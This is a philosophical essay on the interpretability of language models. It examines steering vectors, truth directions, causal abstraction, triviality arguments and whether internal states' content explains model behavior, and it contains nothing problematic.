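Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They found a steering vector for each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, added a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the traits in the models' text. They measured the change in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Across ten random vectors per trait, the change averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

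However, a vector at right angles to v can still have an effect. In the example, (0, 1, 0) is at right angles to v and raises the second score by 1. The random vectors also had a length of 1 however long v was, so they may have made little difference mainly because they were short.

Another of Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests supports this suspicion. They made the random vector as long as v and measured how far the scores for the next token moved. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by 113, and adding the random vector to v moved them by another 118. They stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further than adding one to v, but we should expect this because replacing v also removes its effect. If v and the random vector had unrelated effects of equal size, adding the random vector would move the scores about 0.71 times as far as replacing v with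 it. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. The random vectors therefore changed the output about as much as steering did, though perhaps in ways unrelated to the trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with a vector found by a different method, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine similarity of the two vectors was −0.54, yet the trait scores they produced differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. This would be good evidence that many different vectors can produce the same effect if each vector alone changed the trait by much more than that. In a test on prompts of the kind used to find the vectors, adding a random vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7, far above the threshold. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but it is little evidence that the pushes were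 equivalent.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how much of activation space has no effect is also shaky. Across 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But if they took one activation per prompt, as their definitions suggest, the activations could vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the space would have shown no variation in any case. Pushing along a direction in which activations don't normally vary might also still have a large effect. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that J maps to zero.

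### Random directions, erasure and the number of dimensions

A more informative control is to push along a random direction *instead of* v. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did this with a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They steered Qwen2-7B on 617 questions they had not used to find the direction, and judged its answers by how many words they shared with reference answers. The error rate was 61 percent at the strongest push toward "incorrect" and 52 percent at the strongest push toward "correct", a difference of 9.1 points. Over the same range of pushes, the error rate changed by 0.8 points along a random direction and by 0.3 points along a direction at right angles to the original, and both changes had the opposite sign to the original effect.

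This is good evidence that not every push has the same effect. It is also compatible with Venkatesh and Kurapath's main result. If a random vector has no effect on a trait, adding it to v should not change v's effect, so we would expect the small differences they found if v contained the part that affects the trait.

The control results were less clear in some other models. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction found reduced errors by 2.8 points, while the control direction, at right angles to it, increased them by 4.5. Cho and colleagues subtract one effect from the other and report a specific effect of 7.3 points, but the control had the larger effect. With 617 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effects were 10.0 and 3.2 points with the same sign, which is more convincing. Testing a larger set of random directions in each model would show how unusual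 the found direction is.

Cho and colleagues then tested whether the direction was necessary by erasing it from the activations. In five models, a probe's score for telling correct from incorrect answers fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5, which is chance level. But they ran the probe on stored activations and did not test the model's own answers, so the result shows only what the probe needs. A different method, which erased one direction after another, left scores of 0.72 to 0.75 in the three largest of these models after 32 removals. Information about correctness therefore seems to be spread more widely than the first result suggests.

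They used a third method to estimate how many dimensions carry the effect. They searched for a small set of dimensions that would flip the prediction when swapped between a correct and an incorrect example. The best number was between one and five in every model tested, and they conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions. However, the prediction again came from a classifier on stored activations. The scores also barely depended on the number of dimensions. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were 0.943 with one dimension and 0.935 with 32. We still don't know how many dimensions carry the effect of correctness on what these models write.

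### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Adding a direction that detects a concept can make a model's answers show less of that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report this in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They studied single attention heads in three models, using five concepts that included truthfulness and wealth-seeking. For each head, they computed a direction as the difference between its mean activations on texts with and without the concept. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with a score of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking. If the direction's effect came from its meaning, we would expect the answers to become more wealth-seeking.

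Torop and colleagues found three of these inverted directions for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. They looked for them among the heads that detected each concept well, so their result shows that inverted directions exist in every combination, but not how common they are. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is more reliable when a direction separates the two kinds of example well. That may be true on average even though some directions that detect a concept very well steer the model the opposite way.

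Adding an inverted direction makes the steered head look as if the concept were present. Torop and colleagues found that later heads then tended to look as if it were absent, even before the model had written anything. With ordinary directions, the later heads also looked as if the concept were present. The later heads' response was enough to correctly classify 81 percent of 90 directions as inverted or ordinary.

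A common steering method pushes all the heads that best detect a concept toward that concept. Torop and colleagues reversed the push in the heads that seemed to be inverted, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma 3 12B, the common method left truthfulness at 0.71 when they tried to raise it and increased it to 0.75 when they tried to lower it. With the reversals, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65.

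Content can guide behavior even when a direction is inverted. A thermostat's "warm" reading turns the heating off, and we can explain this by what the reading represents. A head that detects wealth-seeking might similarly be part of a mechanism that limits it. Torop and colleagues don't show that any head works like this, and they treat the response of the later heads as a symptom rather than an explanation. But because it is possible, we can't infer a state's content from its effect alone, or predict its effect from what it detects without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

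### Pushes outside the normal range

A push can also produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network to show how. An activation of four numbers feeds into three units, which each output zero unless their input is positive. The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. Each class has two normal activations, and the push is the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

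| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the push: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the push: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change to "A", as intended. But in the first case the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active for a normal A. The push triggered the answer in a different way, without turning the B into an A, and someone who looked only at the answers would miss this.

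Grant and colleagues also show that several standard interventions, including pushes along a difference of means, move the activations of real models away from their normal distribution. They think this does no harm to most conclusions if the unusual part has no effect on the later layers, as n has none in the example with J. But a change that is harmless on one prompt may alter the answer on another, so researchers would ideally test an intervention in many contexts.

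Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a more general result under realistic assumptions: a steered activation almost certainly matches no activation that any prompt could produce. This is because there are only so many prompts, while activations can vary continuously, so a push is extremely unlikely to land exactly on a point that a prompt produces. A steered activation can still be meaningful, just as a thermometer reading can be meaningful even if the thermometer has never shown that temperature before. It matters more whether steered activations come close enough to normal ones for the later layers to process them in the usual way, and Mishra and colleagues leave that open.

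Researchers can check for this problem with a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered activations in Gemma 3 to find where the model stores its confidence in an answer. The altered activations stayed within the normal range. Changing the activation at the important position restored 24.3 percent of the original confidence, while an equally large change one token later restored none, so disturbance alone can't explain the difference. Researchers can also avoid straight pushes by steering along the curved surface on which normal activations lie, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes.

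### No special meaning, or one meaning in many vehicles?

If many vectors have the same effect, a skeptic will conclude that none of them has a special meaning, while a defender of content will conclude that several vehicles carry the same content. The vectors v and v + n give little support to either view, because they differ only in n, which has no effect on the later layers. Counting them as separate vehicles would be like counting the same sentence in blue and black ink as two sentences. The skeptic is right that the exact vector has no special status, but the part that both vectors share and that affects the later layers could still be a vehicle.

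Pushes are more interesting when they differ in parts that affect the model. Braun compared steering vectors trained on seven styles of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares three vectors that affect whether a model refuses a request. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the parts of the network that carried their effects overlapped by about 90 percent or more. The parts identified for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others, while a random selection twice as large accounted for less than 10 percent of the effect.

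This fits the idea that several vehicles can carry one content, but a skeptic can explain it more simply. The three pushes may soon lead to nearly the same activation in a later layer, and the position of that activation would then explain why their effects match. Any two pushes that produce the same output must converge somewhere, at the latest in the output itself, so evidence that they converge doesn't show that they had the same content beforehand.

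A better test is whether the pushes still have the same effects on questions that weren't used to find them. Suppose two different vectors both make a model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true, but only one also makes "Canadian dollars" a more likely answer to the question about currency. Then their shared effect on the label gives us no reason to assign them the same content. Marks and Tegmark could run this test on their direction from likely text by adding it while the model processes statements with "not", where likelihood and truth diverge, and checking whether its effects still match those of a truth direction.

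The case for many vehicles would be much stronger if vectors with different effective parts led the model to the same answers about currency and passports, and on new prompts, while keeping activations within their normal range. It would be stronger still if no simple geometric description covered all the resulting states. Researchers could also check whether each push recreates the state the model would normally be in. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers scramble the translation examples in a prompt, so that "dog" goes with the Spanish word for cat, and use steering to restore correct translation. They can compare the steered activation with the one that correct examples produce. If the two match, the push has probably restored the usual vehicle. If the translation is right but the activations differ, the push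 may have created a new vehicle for the same content, or it may have bypassed the usual process entirely, as the push in Grant and colleagues' small network did.

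## Can one network be said to carry out many different computations?

To tell whether steering works through a network's usual process or bypasses it, researchers need to know what that process is. They might describe it as an algorithm whose variables have meanings, such as "these two faces have the same expression". If the network carries out that algorithm, changing the part that corresponds to a variable should change the output in the way the variable's meaning predicts. Researchers can test this with causal abstraction, by matching the network to a simpler causal model. A match would give content a specific role in explaining the output, unless matches are too easy to find.

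### Checking whether two pairs are alike

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two shapes and two faces and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two circles with two smiles, because both pairs match, and for a circle and a diamond with a smile and a frown, because neither pair matches. The answer is "no" for two circles with a smile and a frown.

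A simple algorithm for the task has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes are the same, and to 0 if they differ.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the faces are the same, and to 0 if they differ.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ equals B₂, and "no" otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small network that does the task. It takes four numbers, x₁ and x₂ for the shapes and x₃ and x₄ for the faces, with 1 for a circle or a smile and 0 for a diamond or a frown. The first layer has four units, and each one replaces a negative result with 0:

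h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂ − x₁, h₃ = x₃ − x₄, h₄ = x₄ − x₃

If the faces match, h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. Let a be h₁ + h₂ and b be h₃ + h₄, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The later layers then compute

output = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and again replace a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". (The paper prints the 0.99 weights as positive, but the network would then give the wrong answer when neither pair matches.)

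To test whether h₃ and h₄ together correspond to B₂, a researcher can copy their values from one run into another. Suppose the first run has two circles, a smile and a frown. Then a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "no". In a second run with two smiles, h₃ and h₄ are both 0. Copying these zeros into the first run changes b to 0 and the output to 0, or "yes". The corresponding change to the algorithm, setting B₂ to 1 while B₁ stays at 1, also changes "no" to "yes". The table adds a case where the shapes differ.

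| Shapes | Faces | Network before | Network after copying the zeros | Algorithm after setting B₂ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, circle | Smile, frown | 0.01, "no" | 0, "yes" | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, "yes" |
| Circle, diamond | Smile, frown | 0, "yes" | 0.01, "no" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, "no" |

The same copied values have opposite effects in the two rows. Someone who read these zeros as "the faces are the same" would predict both results correctly, but someone who thought they simply favored "yes" would get the second row wrong.

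According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the formal theory, three operations are enough to build any match of this kind. We used all three here when we ignored the network's second layer, merged h₃ and h₄ into one variable, and merged the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value, "different". The paper compares merging values to Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at every shade of red.

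Trained networks are usually less tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, that is, describing each activation with new coordinates. For example, we can describe (3, 1) by its sum, 4, and its difference, 2. Raising the sum to 6 while keeping the difference gives (4, 2). We can therefore intervene on the sum even though no single unit carries it. Position along a truth direction is the same kind of variable.

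### Three conditions on representation

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask what gives meaning to the states in between. They adopt three conditions that a state has to meet to represent a property in a given task:

1. **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses this information to do the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the state can get the property wrong.

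The units h₃ and h₄ meet all three conditions. Their values depend on whether the faces match, and the later layers need this information to produce the correct answer. If a researcher sets both units to 0 when the faces differ, the network represents the faces as the same and gives the wrong answer.

A truth direction clearly meets the first condition, since probes can read from it whether a statement is true. The second is harder to establish, because the later layers may use other information at the same position, such as how likely the text is.

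Whether the third condition is met depends on what a statement's position represents. A researcher can push "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to the "true" side, but this is a mistake about truth only if the position represents truth. If it represents what people commonly say, then a popular myth that lands on the "true" side is in the right place.

Geiger and colleagues find a similar problem with algorithms. Suppose a trained network treats one mismatched pair as a match and answers wrongly. We could say it carries out a simple algorithm and has misrepresented that pair. But a clumsier algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network perfectly, and then nothing would count as misrepresentation. They suggest the simple algorithm may still explain more, for example if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. So whether a state can misrepresent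 something depends on whether we have a reason to prefer one algorithm over another that fits better.

Meeting the conditions also doesn't answer the argument from form. The algorithm's third step compares two numbers, and it would work the same way if x₃ and x₄ stood for hats. Someone who thinks a state's role determines its content can reply that, given what the inputs mean, representing sameness just is having this role. But this reply works only if the network has one such role and not thousands.

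### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers can use any invertible mapping, however complicated, they can match a network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
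- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its activation and compute the value each of the algorithm's variables would have. When a researcher changes one of those values, the mapping has to turn the new combination back into an activation. Some activation leads to the answer the algorithm would give, so the mapping can return that one. In effect, the mapping carries out the algorithm, while the network gives each input a distinct activation and turns activations into answers.

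Sutter and colleagues then tested whether they could find such mappings in practice, measuring how often a network's answer matched the algorithm's after a swap. On the task with two pairs, linear mappings (which include rotations) worked much less well at the third layer of a small trained network, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With flexible non-linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. On a task with only two possible answers, the most flexible mapping scored over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

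They also used Pythia, a family of small language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named and picks the other one. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, and untrained models can't do the task, so these matches go beyond the theorem. They are also good evidence that a perfect match by itself gives no information about what a model computes.

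### Putnam's automata and Searle's wall

Philosophers had raised a similar worry about all physical objects. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* quotes John Searle's 1992 claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. These are called triviality arguments because they would make it trivially true that a system carries out a given computation.

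For example, we could record the state of a wall at three successive moments and label the states "2", "plus 3" and "5". Under these labels, the wall has gone through the steps of an addition. The usual reply is that the labels cover only what actually happened. A calculator would have shown 6 if someone had entered "2 plus 4", but nothing about the wall determines what it would have done with different input. Chalmers therefore required that a system divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

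The mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem pass a test of this kind, because they also predict what happens when a researcher swaps values between inputs. This makes their result more troubling than Searle's wall in one way, but it is less troubling in another, because a wall gives no answers and the theorem applies only to networks that already give the right ones.

Geiger and colleagues think the theorem might even be good news, because for any suitable algorithm, a researcher could in principle change a network's output by changing variables with familiar meanings, such as "same shape". But being able to control a network through such variables doesn't mean the network represents them. The researcher could control an untrained model in terms of who gave what to whom, even though the model doesn't represent that information.

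### Allowing only linear mappings

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear mappings. They are too simple to carry out most algorithms themselves, and a later layer can easily read linearly encoded information. In the largest Pythia model, the match under a linear mapping rose over training roughly as the model's accuracy did, while the match under the most flexible mapping was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't turn it into a principled reason for preferring linear mappings. This restriction would also miss some real variables. For example, small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's place in the sequence in the vector's length. A linear mapping can't separate the two.

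Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no connection to anything later, so it can't affect the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has two values. The first is this unit's, and the second makes the next verb "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

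Suppose a researcher treats the sum of the two numbers as one variable and their difference as another, as in the rotation example. The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman, and the man's difference is −1. Copying the woman's sum into the man's activation and keeping his difference gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". The sum combines a number that only records gender with one that only controls the verb, so the swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, when it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

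They found parasite features in real models with mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. One seemed to show how Llama-3.1-8B carries a 1 in addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this often worked. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions their mapping had found, the model's accuracy on sums only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model doesn't normally rely on these dimensions to add.

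Sutter and colleagues suspect that a probe's direction could mislead in the same way if it happened to control an unrelated output. This seems less likely for the best directions Marks and Tegmark found, which they computed from averages and did not adjust to produce the answer "TRUE". It is still possible, because the averages also reflect anything else that differs between the two groups of statements.

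### Judging an interpretation by new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an interpretation by how well it predicts what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we conclude that she has a general state for "these two are the same". She should then also succeed with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, her state represented at most something narrower, such as two faces having the same expression. Huang and colleagues made similar predictions about language models. They found variables with linear mappings and used them to predict whether models would still be right about whether a price lay between two numbers when the price was in Turkish lira.

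This test explains what was wrong with the flexible mappings. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a mapping for the Juana task on names it had not been trained on, the match failed. Apparently the mapping had learned particular names rather than who gave something to whom. The test also gives a reason to start with linear mappings without insisting on them, because a variable that the network can easily read is more likely to matter for new inputs too.

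However, the test needs to cover more than swaps. The link between gender and verbs still had an effect on sentences that the researchers had not used to find it, but it fails as an account of the model's ordinary behavior, since the model doesn't write "the woman are". The carrying variable is harder to reject, because an algorithm that carries a 1 also predicts the model's ordinary answers. The problem showed up only when researchers removed the two dimensions. Removal would also be worth trying with a truth direction. If a model labels statements just as well without the direction, the model probably doesn't normally depend on it.

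### One gate, two computations

Even a good test may not single out one computation. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high exactly when at least one of its inputs is high. Whether it computes "or" or "and" depends on which voltage we count as true.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
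| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| Low | High | High | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| High | Low | High | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The fourth column is the table for "or" and the fifth is the table for "and". Shagrir's claim is much weaker than Putnam's or Searle's, because his requires only that some systems carry out more than one computation. Allowing only linear mappings doesn't rule out the second computation, since exchanging "true" and "false" only reverses a sign.

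Shagrir imagines connecting the gate to an arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. In one setup, high voltages represent pressure and the arm moves if either side is pressed. In the other, low voltages represent pressure and the arm moves only if both sides are pressed. We would explain the arm's movements in the first setup by saying the gate computes "or", and in the second by saying it computes "and". Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which explanation is right.

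Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, use this kind of case against the argument from form. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that computations are not sensitive to content, but deny that content must therefore be causally irrelevant. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. One physical state can realize several computations.
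2. The content of the state helps determine which of them the system performs.
3. The computation that the system performs brings about its behavior.
4. So content can be causally relevant to behavior even though no step of the computation responds to content.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Frances Egan, whose theory of computation Shagrir was criticizing, rejects the second premise. The two arms move differently because their sensors send the gate different voltages, which is a fact about causes, not about representation. Egan thinks that once we know how the gate responds to each voltage, we don't need content to settle anything else.

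A defender could reply that these causal facts are part of what gives the voltages their content. In his earlier examples, Shagrir assumes that a state represents whatever it regularly varies with. On that view, changing what a high voltage represents means rewiring the sensors, which changes the behavior. If the first arm's sensors sent a low voltage when pressed, the arm would move unless both sides were pressed. This reply is reasonable for the arm but harder to apply to a language model, because no wire connects the model in Leeds to the kettles while it runs.

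Even if we accept the second premise, the conclusion also requires the assumption that whatever determines which computation a system performs is relevant to the computation's effects. Similar assumptions fail in other cases. Whether a man unlocking a door is coming home or committing burglary depends on who owns the house, but ownership doesn't help turn the key. Harbecke and Shagrir also leave open how higher-level causes are related to physical ones, so their argument doesn't answer Kim's.

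We can test the assumption on the imaginary island where people use "TRUE" to mean false. Suppose our network evaluates sentences with two halves, and prints "TRUE" only if both halves have a positive projection on the truth direction. For us, a positive projection represents a half as true, so the network computes "and". For the islanders, a positive projection represents a half as false, and "TRUE" means false. Their identical network therefore labels the whole sentence false only if both halves are false, so it computes "or". If externalism applies to these networks, content settles which computation each one performs, as Harbecke and Shagrir's argument requires, but both networks still print the same word when given the same text.

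## What makes a direction mean "true", and does that meaning explain anything?

The islanders' network computed "or" only because we took a positive projection to mean "false" there, and we based that reading on how the islanders use their words. Many philosophers would determine an internal state's meaning differently. They disagree about whether a truth direction means "true" and whether that meaning could explain anything the model does.

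Whether a direction means "true" matters for whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that to count as having beliefs, a model might need to tag sentences systematically as true or false and use the tags to work out what to write. They think the evidence on this is unsettled. A truth direction looks like such a tag, but it would not be enough for belief if it meant "people often say this".

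### Four meanings for one direction

The true statements in Marks and Tegmark's experiments are also plausible, widely believed and likely to be asserted, so a truth direction could have any of these four meanings. Less ordinary statements pull the meanings apart:

| Statement | True | Plausible | Widely believed | Likely to be asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elephant is heavier than a teaspoon | yes | yes | yes | no |
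| Bats are blind | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Marie Curie was born in Kraków | no | yes | no | no |
| Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landings than to the building of the Great Pyramid | yes | no | no | yes |

Hardly anyone bothers to say that an elephant outweighs a teaspoon, while the fact about Cleopatra is surprising enough to be popular as trivia.

Suppose the statements about elephants and bats project onto the positive side of the direction, and the ones about Curie and Cleopatra onto the negative side. This pattern fits "widely believed" perfectly, but it also fits "true" if the model is wrong about bats and Cleopatra, as many people are. To choose between these meanings, we need to know what would make a positive projection for "Bats are blind" a mistake.

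The same problem arises with frogs. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves, which is usually a fly. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan lists several candidates for what the frog's visual state represents, including a fly, food, and a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

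### What the direction carries information about

On informational accounts, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that p only if p has probability 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein connect these accounts with probes. In the Othello network, for example, probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein see no special barrier to language models representing the world if representing something means carrying information about it.

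A truth direction carries information about too many things. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 statements, of which 500 are true, 500 are widely believed, and 500 have a positive projection onto the direction. If 460 of the statements with a positive projection are true and 470 are widely believed, a positive projection raises the probability of truth from 50 to 92 percent and the probability of wide belief from 50 to 94 percent. Both fall short of Dretske's strict standard but meet the weaker one.

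We could choose the property with the strongest correlation, but then the meaning would depend on which statements the researcher tested. In Marks and Tegmark's data, truth correlated positively with likelihood for plain Spanish statements and negatively for statements with "not". Some correlations may also be accidental. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a proof that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and whatever property researchers are looking for.

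Informational accounts also have difficulty with error. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state in someone as a dog does, the state carries the information that a dog or a badly lit horse is present. If the state means that, the person hasn't made a mistake about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A positive projection could similarly mean "true or a popular myth", which would make the model right about bats.

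It is also debatable how much information about the world reaches a model through the people who wrote its training text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant obstacle in how often people write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. For simple geography the link seems reliable enough, since most people who write about Paris place it in France.

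Even so, it is hard to see how a correlation could help produce a particular output. When a researcher pushes the activation for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to the positive side, its position no longer indicates that the sentence is true, because the researcher put it there. The later layers respond to the position anyway. A defender can say that the activation's meaning depends on what it indicates when nobody interferes, so the steered model is like a thermometer held over a candle. That is a fair account of the error, but it gives the usual correlation no role in producing this answer.

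Steering is more useful for checking that the information belongs to the model and not just to the probe. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that learns the rules of Othello in its own training, reads the past moves from the Othello network's activations, and computes the board itself. It would be accurate even if the network didn't represent the board. The edits that changed the network's moves are strong evidence against this possibility, but we can't tell from them which of several correlated properties the state represents.

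### What training selected

Dretske's later account tries to give information a causal role by looking at how a state acquired its effects. In 1988 he described the task as showing how the relationship that gives a state its meaning can explain why the state has its effects (quoted in O'Brien, *How Does Mind Matter?*).

Dretske's simplest example is a thermostat. As a room cools, a metal strip bends, closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The cold explains why the strip bends now. But the manufacturer made the strip part of the switch because its shape indicates the temperature, and on his account this gives it the function of indicating the temperature. If someone cools the strip with an ice cube in a warm room, the strip fails at this function and misrepresents the room as cold. In people, learning or evolution plays the manufacturer's role. Suppose that as a child, Ana got wet several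 times after ignoring dark skies. She learned to fetch an umbrella when she was in the internal state that dark skies produced, and she learned this because the state indicated rain.

For a language model, the equivalent of natural selection is gradient descent, the training method that changes each weight slightly after a batch of text to make the right next word more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein think the two are similar enough for accounts of this kind to apply. Unlike mutations, the changes to weights are not random, but both processes tend to keep what works.

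We can follow the process with a single weight. Let s be an internal state that is +1 for some statements and −1 for others, and let the model's log odds of "TRUE" be ws. The weight w starts at 0, so at first the state has no effect on the answer. After each example, training changes the weight to

w + η(t − p)s

where p is the probability the model gave to "TRUE", t is 1 if the next word was "TRUE" and 0 if it was "FALSE", and η sets the size of the step. Take η = 0.5. The model reads "Paris is in France", with s = +1 and p = 0.5, and the next word is "TRUE". The weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Then it reads "Oslo is in Kenya", with s = −1. The log odds are now −0.25, so p is about 0.44, and the next word is "FALSE". The weight rises by 0.5 × (−0.44) × (−1) = 0.22, to about 0.47.

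The weight rises each time the state matches the label and falls each time they disagree. If they match in a share r of the examples and the training steps are small, the weight settles near ln(r / (1 − r)). When r is 90 percent, this is about 2.2, and the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 90 percent when s is +1. When r is 50 percent, the weight is 0, and the state never comes to affect the answer. So the strength of the state's effect depends on how well it indicated the label during training, which is the kind of explanation Dretske wanted.

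But the labels in the formula are only words that somebody wrote. Williams argues that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, selects for probable continuations, whether or not they are true. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital, even though it correctly predicts what people will write. This seems to favor reading the direction as "likely to be asserted" rather than "true".

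Later training may select for truth. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Raters can prefer an answer because it is true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false one counts as a failure. But a rater who thinks bats are blind will reward a model for saying so. Ratings select for truth only as far as the raters know it or look it up, so this training alone doesn't clearly separate "true" from "widely believed".

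Coelho Mollo and Millière add that examples in a prompt can set a standard of truth for the task at hand, even for a model without this later training. Marks and Tegmark's patching prompt may have set such a standard, since it began with two correctly labeled statements. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't explain why they have their values.

The function of a whole model also doesn't determine the function of one state inside it. Williams describes a model that has to write like someone bad at geography. It might first represent the real capitals and then give different ones, so representing the truth would help it predict falsehoods. Pre-training could therefore select a state because it tracks truth, even though the training rewards only probable text.

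### What history can explain

Once training is over, w and s produce the answer, and it makes no difference how w got its value. In Donald Davidson's Swampman story, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a man. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that the copy would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire some as it interacted with the world and learned. We can also imagine a swamp network, a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained model's weights. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but on an account like Dretske's its states would mean nothing.

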